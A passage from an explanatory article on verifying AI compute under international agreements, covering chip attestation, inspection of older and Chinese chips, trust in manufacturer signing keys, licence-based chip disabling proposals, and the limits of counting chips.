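| Signal delay | The greatest distance a chip could be from a server | The chip's private key and the server |
| Network tap | What data passed through a cable | The tap, and that it covers all the relevant cables |
| Power meter | Roughly how hard the machines worked | The meter, and that it covers the whole supply |
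| Recomputation | That declared work gives the recorded result | The place where the rerun happens |

### Older chips and Chinese chips

Nvidia first built this kind of attestation into the H100 generation, so a party could not use it to check older chips, such as the A100s on which DeepSeek ran experiments for R1. Scher and Thiergart suggest attaching a secure processor to existing chips. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, though it would then have to go on millions of chips. Until then, inspectors could count the older chips in person and use cameras to make sure none left the building.

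American law cannot require Huawei to add a reporting feature to its chips. Ansari warns that governments can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and China is investing heavily in its own. An agreement would have to set a standard that Chinese manufacturers also accepted, which would be easier to negotiate before each country had filled its data centres with incompatible designs.

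### Who holds the keys

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, one of its export chips. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

Whatever the regulator's motives, China has some reason to worry about future chips. Ansari describes a proposal for chips that would drop to 1% of their normal performance when a licence expired. Foster plans to introduce a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and the licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect. A licensing system could use much of the secure hardware that attestation uses, so a Chinese official might see little difference between a chip that reports to Washington and one that Washington can switch off.

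The manufacturer's signing keys are even more sensitive than the key inside each chip. Whoever controls them could certify a fake chip or approve software that reports a false measurement. China would have to trust that the US government had not pressured Nvidia. If China used Huawei's chips, the United States would have to rely on certificates from a company that China could pressure, which is not much better than relying on the declaration the certificates were meant to check. Ansari considers tampering during design or manufacture a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips, because one hidden change could affect a whole production run.

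Both sides could inspect a published design for the security processor, then open randomly chosen chips to check whether they matched it. They could also limit the processor to signing reports, so that it could not disable the chip. That would give up a way of enforcing the agreement but remove the strongest objection to the processor.

### Chips that never reply

Attestation can also help inspectors count chips. A manufacturer that issues a certificate for every chip has a record of how many it has made, so inspectors could subtract the chips that respond from that total and investigate the rest. The missing chips might be broken, in storage or in a secret data centre, and the record would not show which. It would also leave out chips made before certificates existed, and any that a manufacturer had produced without telling the inspectors.

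Attestation can support a claim about a chip that a party presents, but it cannot show that the party has no other chips. Every chip on the party's register could send a valid reply from the right place while unregistered chips trained a banned model.
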